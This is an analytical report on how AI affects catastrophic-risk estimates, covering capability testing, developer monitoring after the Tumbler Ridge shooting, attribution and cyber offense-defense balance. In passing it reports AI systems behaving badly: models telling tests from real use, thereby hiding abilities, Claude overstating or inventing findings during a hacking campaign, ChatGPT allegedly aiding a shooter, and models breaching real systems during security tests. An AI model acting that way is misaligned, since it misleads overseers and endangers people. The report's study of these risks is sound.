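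Removing a model's safeguards may not reveal all of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did poorly on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could also hide dangerous abilities.

Testing outdated models is harder to avoid, because good trials are slow. The laboratory trial took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. Until that happens, a result from 2025 is better read as a rough lower estimate of what current models add than as a measurement of it.

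A small study can overstate or understate how much AI helps. In a group of eight, one unusually good participant who scores 80 instead of 20 raises the average by 7.5 points. So it's worth checking the range of plausible results as well as the average, and whether the researchers chose their measure of success in advance.

People also often mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference." If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks in the laboratory trial, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. Its actual result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. A risk estimate should therefore use that whole range, adjusted for newer models, rather than zero.

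## Judge what AI does to detection and attribution

If a plotter's ability doubles but their chance of staying undetected halves, they are no more likely to succeed. AI may change both, and its effect on detection depends on where warning of the plot would otherwise have come from.

### Warnings that come from other people

The main worry is that someone who gets advice and labor from an AI model needs fewer accomplices, teachers and suppliers, so fewer people have a chance to notice the plot.

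Informants and undercover agents probably lose the most, because they mainly hear from plotters who want help. In the US study by Strom and colleagues, 12 of the 68 foiled plots first came to light this way. If AI had made all 12 requests for help unnecessary and no other clue had turned up, the authorities would have foiled 65% of the study's 86 plots instead of 79%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some of those plotters wanted weapons or recruits, which a chatbot can't provide, and others would have exposed themselves through a different mistake.

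Teachers and experts matter for the same reason. A scientist who gets strange questions can ask what they are for, or call the police. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit people with scientific training, but a model could now answer some of the questions that such people would have answered.

AI's effect on warnings from friends and relatives is harder to predict. People who reveal a plan are often boasting or in distress, and a helpful model doesn't remove either reason to talk. Some may confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, so that the warning reaches only the company that runs it, or nobody, while others will tell a chatbot about a plan they would never have mentioned to a person.

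Sellers of dangerous materials should notice suspicious orders about as often as before. The company that reported Khalid Aldawsari's order in 2011 would have received the same order if AI had helped him plan his attack. Police investigating other crimes will still come across plots by accident. Intercepted messages become less useful if plotters need to write to fewer people, and every source of detection becomes somewhat less useful if AI shortens the preparation.

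The formula for group size gives a rough estimate of how much replacing accomplices with AI helps a plot stay hidden. If each member adds a 10% risk of exposure, a group of five has a 59% chance of staying unnoticed, while one person who uses AI in place of the other four has a 90% chance. If the model's developer has a separate 20% chance of exposing the plot, the lone plotter's chance falls to 72%. The developer would need about a 34% chance of exposing the plot to bring it down to the group's 59%.

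There is little evidence so far that AI has replaced accomplices in violent plots. Even the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a human supplier. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, and that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

### What developers can see

Anthropic discovered that campaign because it controls the computers Claude runs on. Using a hosted model leaves a record that its developer can search, whereas a human accomplice might have stayed silent. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

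Developers generally search these records with automatic checks that flag suspicious conversations, and employees can then review the account and close it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews users who seem to be planning to harm others, and that the company may tell the police if the threat is imminent. Google's policies allow it to give the authorities a user's information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury.

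The companies also publish reports on misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. In January 2025 Google said that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. These figures are mostly about hackers, scammers and propagandists. They don't show how many people planning violence the companies noticed or missed, so they can't be used to estimate the 20% or 34% in the example above.

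### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The attack was well below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but it shows in unusual detail what an AI developer can notice and fail to pass on.

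Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the school shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities" in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Over several days, she had reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

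OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," and it judged that the account didn't show one. OpenAI also said reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. British Columbia is now suing the company in California for allegedly failing to notify police of threats, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's safety team recommended a report and that the company's leaders overruled the team.

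She got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave her advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If this is true, OpenAI's safeguards failed as well as its monitoring.

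Other people also had warnings. Police had visited the home over her mental health and seized guns, which they later returned to their owner. An FBI complaint alleges that she spent months discussing tactics, locations and weapons with a man in Washington state on Discord, a messaging service (Shen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms*). US prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder, and he pleaded not guilty (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*).

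If the complaint is accurate, AI did not replace an accomplice in this case. She had a chatbot and a human confidant, and neither the chatbot's company nor the confidant called the police. The failure resembles older cases in which someone learned of a danger and didn't report it.

It is uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The Discord messages about preparing it date from November 2025 onward, so the police might have found no plan in June. But they already knew the household, and a report might have made them more careful about the guns. Requiring that the threat be imminent also loses most of the time available for prevention. Kaplan estimated that jihadist plots in the United States last 270 days on average, and for most of that time an attack isn't imminent.

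### Thresholds and false alarms

Developers need some threshold, because very few of the many people who write about violence commit it. Novelists, gamers and angry teenagers can all have alarming conversations.

Suppose a service has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It produces 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 1,100 (0.09%) is real. People often confuse this figure with the detector's 90% catch rate and assume that an alert has a 90% chance of being right.

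A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more plotters. Human review can do better if reviewers notice things the detector can't detect. The last two rows of the table use invented error rates.

| Method | Plotters flagged | Others flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Stricter threshold | 30 | 1,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Original detector, then human review | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |

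A large company can afford the review. At ten minutes per alert, 100,000 alerts take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine full-time employees. But if the company sent all of them to the police and each case took ten hours, officers would spend a million hours on them, or a year's work for about 500 people.

Even with this many false alarms, checking every alert might be justified. If each police check cost $2,000, checking all 100,000 alerts would cost about $200 million, or $2.2 million per plotter found. US agencies usually value preventing a death at more than that, so the checks could be worth the money if enough of the 90 plotters would otherwise have killed someone. The better arguments against the checks are that there are too few officers, that 100,000 innocent people would be intruded on, and that plotters could move to services that nobody monitors.

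An error rate also affects more people if it applies to each conversation rather than to each user. If the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of conversations and each user has 100 of them, it will wrongly flag about 1% of users, or 10 million people.

To judge OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked as alarming in June 2025 and what their owners went on to do. The account looks like an obvious case in hindsight, but without that information we can't tell how many homes police would have visited under a rule strict enough to catch it.

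### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," according to DW. The company also announced immediate steps in February. According to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for contacting the police. A looser threshold for contacting the police would catch more people like the shooter but also produce more false alarms.

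In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. These steps might calm someone in distress, but they wouldn't inform the police.

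The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would require social media services to disclose their policies on reporting threats, but would not require them to report threats. Each service would have to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any," for notifying the police of a risk to someone's life, and how many notifications it made. A service could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria. The count would be more useful alongside the number of alarming accounts that the service reviewed and decided not to report. The regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

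DLA Piper notes that the bill excludes private messaging features. The bill therefore probably would not cover the Discord messages in which, according to the FBI, the shooter spent months discussing her plan.

The online safety bill falls short of what British Columbia wanted, The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September the province also asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

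Others think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill makes chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear duties and heavy penalties. The concern is reasonable because a company that faces fines for missing a threat but not for a false alarm will tend to report too much. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's own legal review, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

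No new duty was in force by early December 2026. The responsible minister had just cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill before a parliamentary committee (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist told the same committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Even some basic facts remain in dispute. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooter's use of ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

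### Open-weight models

None of this monitoring works when a plotter runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because the conversation never reaches the developer. If a cloud company runs the model for its customers, it may have records, but it didn't build the model and may not look for misuse.

If 30 of the 100 plotters in the earlier example used open-weight models privately, the detector would catch 63 plotters instead of 90. False alarms would stay at about 100,000, so each alert would be less likely to be real. Stricter monitoring of hosted models could increase the share of plotters who switch to open-weight models.

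Not everyone would switch, because many plotters are careless. The Tumbler Ridge shooter apparently went back to the service that had banned her. Monitoring hosted models is therefore probably most useful against impulsive individuals and least useful against patient, technically skilled groups, which could do more harm. As open-weight models spread, anyone making estimates for these groups should rely little on warnings from developers. Relatives, sellers and investigators can still notice what plotters do offline.

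### AI in police and intelligence work

Police and intelligence services often have more information than they can read. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI about a young man in Parkland, Florida. The FBI's tip line never passed the warning to local agents, and the following month he killed 17 people at a school there. AI could rank tips so that people read the most urgent ones first. The US Justice Department already lists an FBI system for this purpose.

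There is little public evidence on how well such systems work, and much of it covers easier tasks. In 2018 Britain's Home Office announced a program that detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos and wrongly flagged only about 50 in every million other videos. That is half the false alarm rate in the example above. But the program had many similar videos to learn from. Plots are rare and differ from one another, so we shouldn't expect a system to find plotters as accurately.

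Translation is a more straightforward use. In 2004 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had more than 120,000 hours of untranslated recordings related to terrorism. Machines can now roughly translate such recordings quickly, but their mistakes can have serious consequences. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his caption "good morning" as "attack them." They released him after a few hours. Machine translation is safer for choosing what a human translator should check than for deciding whom to arrest.

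Linking records can turn several weak signs into a stronger one. In the earlier example, the detector produced 90 true alerts and 100,000 false ones. If police had recently seized guns from the homes of half the real plotters and 1% of the people wrongly flagged, checking for both signs would leave 45 plotters and 1,000 others, so about 1 alert in 23 would be real. The gain is smaller if the two signs tend to occur together in harmless people, for example because both reflect a mental health crisis.

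Links between records rarely triggered the investigations that Strom and colleagues studied, but the Tumbler Ridge case makes such links look promising. The police there knew about the guns and OpenAI knew about the conversations, but nobody had put the two together. AI might make linking records more useful by searching them faster, but it can't search records that police don't have. Giving police everyone's conversations would be a large intrusion for what may be a small benefit.

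### Attribution and deterrence

AI may make it easier to attribute an attack to an individual who used a hosted model or an online service. OpenAI gave police the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, and the complaint against her alleged accomplice draws on months of messages. The FBI arrested him eight months after the attack.

Attribution is harder when the attacker is a state or a skilled group. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among the features earlier researchers saw as typical of cyber conflict. Lohn adds that criminals often work from countries that protect them and sometimes take direction from those governments. Some are state hackers earning extra money. Identifying the person who carried out an attack may therefore not establish which government, if any, was behind it.

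AI could make attribution harder by enlarging the pool of suspects. Lohn describes terrorists' technical ability in cyberattacks as historically low, while states have some of the most advanced capabilities. A very sophisticated attack has therefore suggested that a state was responsible. If a model gives a small group the same abilities, investigators can infer much less from sophistication. Attackers who use the same few models may also leave more similar traces. But AI can help investigators compare far more evidence, and a developer may recognize an attack from its own records, as Anthropic did in 2025. Lohn expects AI to improve some aspects of cyber conflict and hinder others, and finds no single answer to which side gains overall.

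The 2001 anthrax attacks show how slow and uncertain attribution can be without AI. Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attacks, and the US government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators took nearly seven years to identify Bruce Ivins as the culprit, and no court ever tested the case against him.

Mistakes weaken deterrence by punishment in two ways. A guilty government may escape, and an innocent one may be punished, which gives it less reason to hold back. If p is the chance that a government will be blamed if it attacks, q is the chance that it will be blamed for someone else's attack if it doesn't, and f is the penalty, then attacking adds this much to its expected penalty:

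`Added penalty = (p − q) × f`

Suppose the penalty is equivalent to losing $100 billion. If p is 60% and q is 5%, attacking adds $55 billion to the expected penalty. If AI-assisted attacks are harder to trace, so that p falls to 40% and q rises to 15%, attacking adds only $25 billion. A one-third drop in the chance of correct blame, combined with the rise in q, has cut the deterrent by more than half.

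Delay also weakens deterrence. A leader who expects to leave office in two years may not worry about being blamed in five. If investigators need six months to identify an attacker who can strike every month, the attacker could strike six times before facing any punishment. But pressure to retaliate quickly may lead a government to act on weak evidence, which raises q.

Attribution does much less to deter attackers who expect to die or who want credit for the attack, though it can still lead police to their suppliers and accomplices. Deterrence by denial doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. A hospital that has fixed the flaw in its software is equally protected against a criminal gang and a foreign government.

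## For cyberattacks, compare finding flaws with fixing them

A hospital can't fix a software flaw until someone has found it and written a patch, and an attacker may find it first. The balance in cyberattacks therefore depends largely on who finds flaws first and how long it takes to fix them. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it speeds up some stages of fixing them more than others.

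### A model of the search for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the search as a contest over a fixed number of flaws, N, in the defender's software. A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker has a zero-day. The expected number of zero-days is

`E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N`

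Here min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't be more than N. The rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If there are 10 flaws and each side finds 2, the defender has missed 80% of them, so the attacker expects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
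| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls to zero. The last column is not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis and assumes that each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws at random. It matters because an attacker may need only one zero-day. By that measure, defenders gain almost nothing until they have found nearly every flaw.

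Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four properties that together are enough to produce the rise and fall. The rise comes from gap exploitation, meaning that at lower levels of investment the attacker is likely to cover some points the defender has left open, because two searches that each find a few flaws at random will rarely find the same ones. The fall depends on the other three properties. Local defense superiority means that an attack fails at any point the defender has fully covered, so a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender knows about it. Defensive saturation means that the defender can cover every point by investing enough. Aggregative success means that the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but has a real chance of success if it succeeds at even one.

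The model assumes the two searches are unrelated. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws does little to stop them. That is roughly right at the low end of the table, where a defender who finds 2 flaws out of 10 fixes only a fifth of those the attacker has found. AI could change this if both sides use the same few AI models and so find the same flaws. If both sides find the same 5 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days instead of 2.5, but only if the defender runs the AI model at least as early as the attacker does.

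Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they should help attackers at first, unless attackers and defenders find enough of the same flaws to outweigh that advantage. In the long run, the tools favor defenders only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their software, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

It is hard to know how close that is. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, describes most modern software as "dense" with flaws and the supply in complex software as effectively inexhaustible. If a large program has 1,000 flaws and each side goes from finding 50 to finding 200, the expected number of zero-days rises from about 48 to 160. On this view, better tools could favor attackers for years.

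### New flaws, slow repairs and abandoned systems

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add with every release. A company that finds 40 flaws a month while its programmers add 50 gets further from saturation, however good its tools are. AI now writes a lot of code, so it may add flaws as well as find them.

In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, or software repair, and everyone who uses the program has to install it. Until then, local defense superiority doesn't hold, because the attacker can still use the flaw against anyone without the patch.

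We can add this delay to the model by assuming that some share of machines never get the patches. Flaws the defender has found then still work against those machines. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can use against a machine, on average.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Everyone patches | 30% of machines unpatched | 50% of machines unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
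| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

With 30% of machines unpatched, defenders lose most of the eventual benefit of better tools, and with half unpatched, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because attackers can also learn from published patches about flaws they had not found themselves.

Some systems will never get a patch because their maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. For these, better tools can only help attackers, unless the owner replaces the system or disconnects it from the internet. An average across all machines can hide this problem, because a country could patch 95% of its computers while most of the ones that control its water pumps are in the other 5%.

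### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could, under the right conditions, let someone without an account run code on a server.

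The flaws were more than ten years old. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them at the time, so they stayed unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the small team of maintainers already knew of the problem. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit the bugs and told the foundation, which then spent months getting patches to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone.

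At least a few attackers acted before the public release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the discovery of the bugs to a working exploit by researchers | About two years |
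| From the researchers' report to the public patches | Months |
| From the first known attack attempts to the public patches | Four days |
| From the public patches to their installation | Different for each server; many were still unpatched at the end of October |

AI appears to have mattered most for the first of these intervals, by helping to find ways to exploit bugs that had seemed harmless. Large software projects keep lists of minor bugs to fix someday, and developers can no longer safely assume that a bug nobody can exploit today will stay that way. AI seems to have done much less to shorten the last interval, because every server's owner had to notice the warning and act on it.

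*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably true of most attackers, but the attempts on October 17 show that some knew of the flaws before most defenders could fix them.

The damage was much smaller than many people had feared. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies around the world took websites offline on the day of the release. Others, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, limited access to their sites. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patches came out, but not all attempts succeed, and Whittaker found no initial wave of mass hacking. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

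In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the reaction had been excessive. The low damage doesn't settle this, because the reaction may have helped limit it. Whittaker attributes the low damage mainly to early patches for large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. If hosts with early patches ran 60% of PHP servers (an invented figure), attackers could have reached at most 40% on the day of the release. Defenders succeeded, but their success depended on people keeping a secret for months and on the flaws being hard to exploit.

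Money was another weak point. Whittaker notes that the foundation is getting more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. Using AI to find ten times as many flaws doesn't help much if the same few people have to check every report and write every fix, though AI could also help them with that work.

### The Five Eyes warning

Four months before the PHP emergency, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned business leaders that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (June 22, 2026), the agencies said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defense within months rather than years. They were particularly concerned about unsupported systems and operational systems with long update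 cycles.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shorter interval could matter. Suppose 20% of users install a patch within a day and 60% within two weeks. If attackers need two weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, 40% of users are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If AI lets attackers do it in a day, 80% are vulnerable. The number of potential victims doubles even though nobody has found a new flaw. To get back to 40%, 60% of users would have to install the patch within a day instead of two weeks.

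The agencies advised installing patches faster, replacing old systems, limiting who and what can connect to important systems, and practicing recovery from an attack. They acknowledged that none of this was new. Their statement contains no data on attacks, so it is better evidence of what well-informed officials expected than of what had happened. The agencies may know things they can't publish, but they were trying to persuade executives to act, which gave them a reason to emphasize the danger.

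### What defenders and attackers have done with AI

Besides finding flaws one at a time, defenders can approach saturation by writing proofs, which can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has thought to look for. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, pieces of code that many programs share. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs first. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

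A proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out a badly designed login page or a stolen password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use. Still, this is the best evidence so far that saturation is possible, at least for some kinds of flaw in some important code.

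*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers have also issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning. The number of patches doesn't show which side is winning. In the first table, the defender finds more flaws in each row, but the number of zero-days rises when the defender goes from finding 2 flaws to 5, then falls when it goes from 5 to 8. To know whether more patches mean that defenders are gaining, we would need to know how many flaws are left. One rough test is whether a new, independent search of the same software mostly finds flaws that its makers already know about.

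On the attackers' side, developers have disclosed intrusions in which AI did much of the work. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, only a small number of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described an operation large enough that it would once have suggested a team. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms.

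Models have also become much more capable since then. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software flaws. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real organizations' systems during security tests. Nobody intended this, so the incidents were not deliberate attacks, but they show that current models can break into real systems.

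Martin notes that in most of these cases the AI models got in by basic means. Many organizations leave themselves open to simple attacks that even a complete search for software flaws would not prevent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers only zero-days, so we can learn little from it about attackers who don't need one.

Even so, Martin reported in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches. Several explanations are possible. Attackers who already succeed with simple methods have little reason to learn new ones. Developers let some defenders use the strongest models first. A ransom gang also needs people to negotiate and move the money, so breaking into twice as many companies might not double its income. Attacks may also have increased without anyone noticing. The lack of an observed rise on that scale is good evidence against the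 most alarming predictions for mid-2026, but only weak evidence about 2027.

### Can defenders let AI act on its own?

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders can. Martin's account of Chismon's argument starts with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' are always political.

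An attacker either gets in or doesn't, and automated systems work well with such clear signals of success. Defenders often can't tell whether their work has succeeded, since a week without incidents may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company. Chismon thinks a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a botched defense that does the same.

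Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes a year to a hospital's network, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. The changes would cause about five outages a year. If staff check every change, that might fall to one outage every two years, but each repair would have to wait for a person. An attacker whose AI fails 95% of the time still gets into 50 of every 1,000 targets.

Lohn lists nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, including that defenders need reliability and have more bureaucracy than attackers. Withers similarly expects unreliable AI to hurt defenders more than attackers, because some attackers don't mind collateral damage.

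The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the opposite case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). He thought defense was worse off mainly because so much of it depends on people, who are slower than automated attacks. If computers take over more of that work, defenders should therefore gain more than attackers. Withers accepts much of this argument and thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it can monitor large networks constantly and respond at the speed of an attack.

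Schneier and Chismon agree that defenders' dependence on people is the problem, but they disagree on whether AI can remove it. Schneier's case looks stronger for finding and repairing flaws in code. A software maker can test a repair on a copy before releasing it, and a proof either passes the checker or fails, so defenders get the same kind of clear signal that attackers do. Chismon is probably right for now about installing patches and responding to intrusions on live systems. If so, AI would speed up the early stages of defense much more than the later ones, as happened with PHP.

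The difference between them may shrink. Chismon proposes judging each defensive task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarizing reports for analysts. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces its joint blog post with the NCSC, which covers uses such as strengthening systems before an attack. But Chismon warns that organizations can't yet rely on automated defense and can't simply wait for it.

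### The cost of searching everywhere

Withers gives another reason why AI might favor attackers. Older security software cost almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the strongest AI models do better when they work longer, which costs more. Attackers can concentrate their spending on a few targets, while defenders have to check everything.

If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all. An attacker who searches only the 50 most promising systems pays $50,000. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the company might pay $500,000 for the same search a year later. But by then the attacker may be using a newer and more expensive model.

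The argument is weaker for software that many organizations share. Thousands of companies may use the same library, and one thorough search for flaws protects all of them if they install the resulting patches. A $1 million search of a program with 10,000 corporate users costs $100 per user. Attackers find it harder to share costs this way because they have to work in secret. The problem is greater for custom software that only one organization uses, such as the control program of an old factory, because nobody else will pay to search it.

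When Withers published this argument in September 2025, he described AI's practical effects on cyberattacks as largely incremental. That description is out of date, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on it.

### From frequent crime to severe harm

Withers cites estimates that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year, or more than $1 trillion including indirect costs such as security spending. Most of this comes from many thefts and frauds, none of which is severe harm by any threshold in use. An increase in cybercrime could therefore do a great deal of damage without making a long blackout much more likely.

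The main difference is how freely the attacker can choose targets. Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" among the arguments for offense and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those for defense. Both can be true, depending on what the attacker wants. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of a target's five independent defenses, the chance of getting past all five is about 3%. A ransom gang that tries 100 such targets can expect about three victims, and doesn't care which ones. An attacker who wants to shut down one particular power company has only the 3% chance.

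| Chance of getting past each defense | One particular target | Victims among 100 targets | Three particular targets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 60%, with AI | 8% | 8 | 1 in 2,100 |

In this example, AI gives the gang two and a half times as many victims, but it makes the three-target attack 15 times as likely. Small improvements multiply in any attack that needs several steps to succeed, although this one remains very unlikely. The last column also assumes that the three targets are unrelated. If they all run the same flawed program, getting into one may be enough to get into all of them, and the chance of success could be close to that for a single target. Lohn lists such shared failures among the internet's typical features, and a flaw in PHP could cause one.

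Getting into a network is also only part of a severe attack. To cut off power or water, the attacker usually has to understand the particular equipment that the computers control. The damage has to last even though engineers can switch to manual operation and use backup supplies and spare parts. An attack meant to support an invasion also has to happen on the right day, which may require keeping access for months. According to Withers, the most sophisticated operations take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labor.

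Past attacks by states with large budgets show how much this extra work matters. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity, but in 2015 engineers restored power by hand within about six hours. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of an Iranian nuclear facility, took years of intelligence work on the equipment inside as well as four zero-days. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected a devastating cyber campaign.

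The most damaging case needed less precision. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their data. It targeted Ukrainian businesses but spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. That is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions, but it would be well above California's $1 billion threshold if lost business counted as property damage. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can skip much of the work of choosing and studying targets.

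Hospitals are also easier to harm than power grids, because they depend on ordinary office computers and delays can injure patients within hours. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. The attackers apparently wanted money, but someone who wanted deaths could attack several hospitals at once and refuse any payment. Better AI for ordinary crime would therefore probably increase the risk of severe harm most at hospitals.

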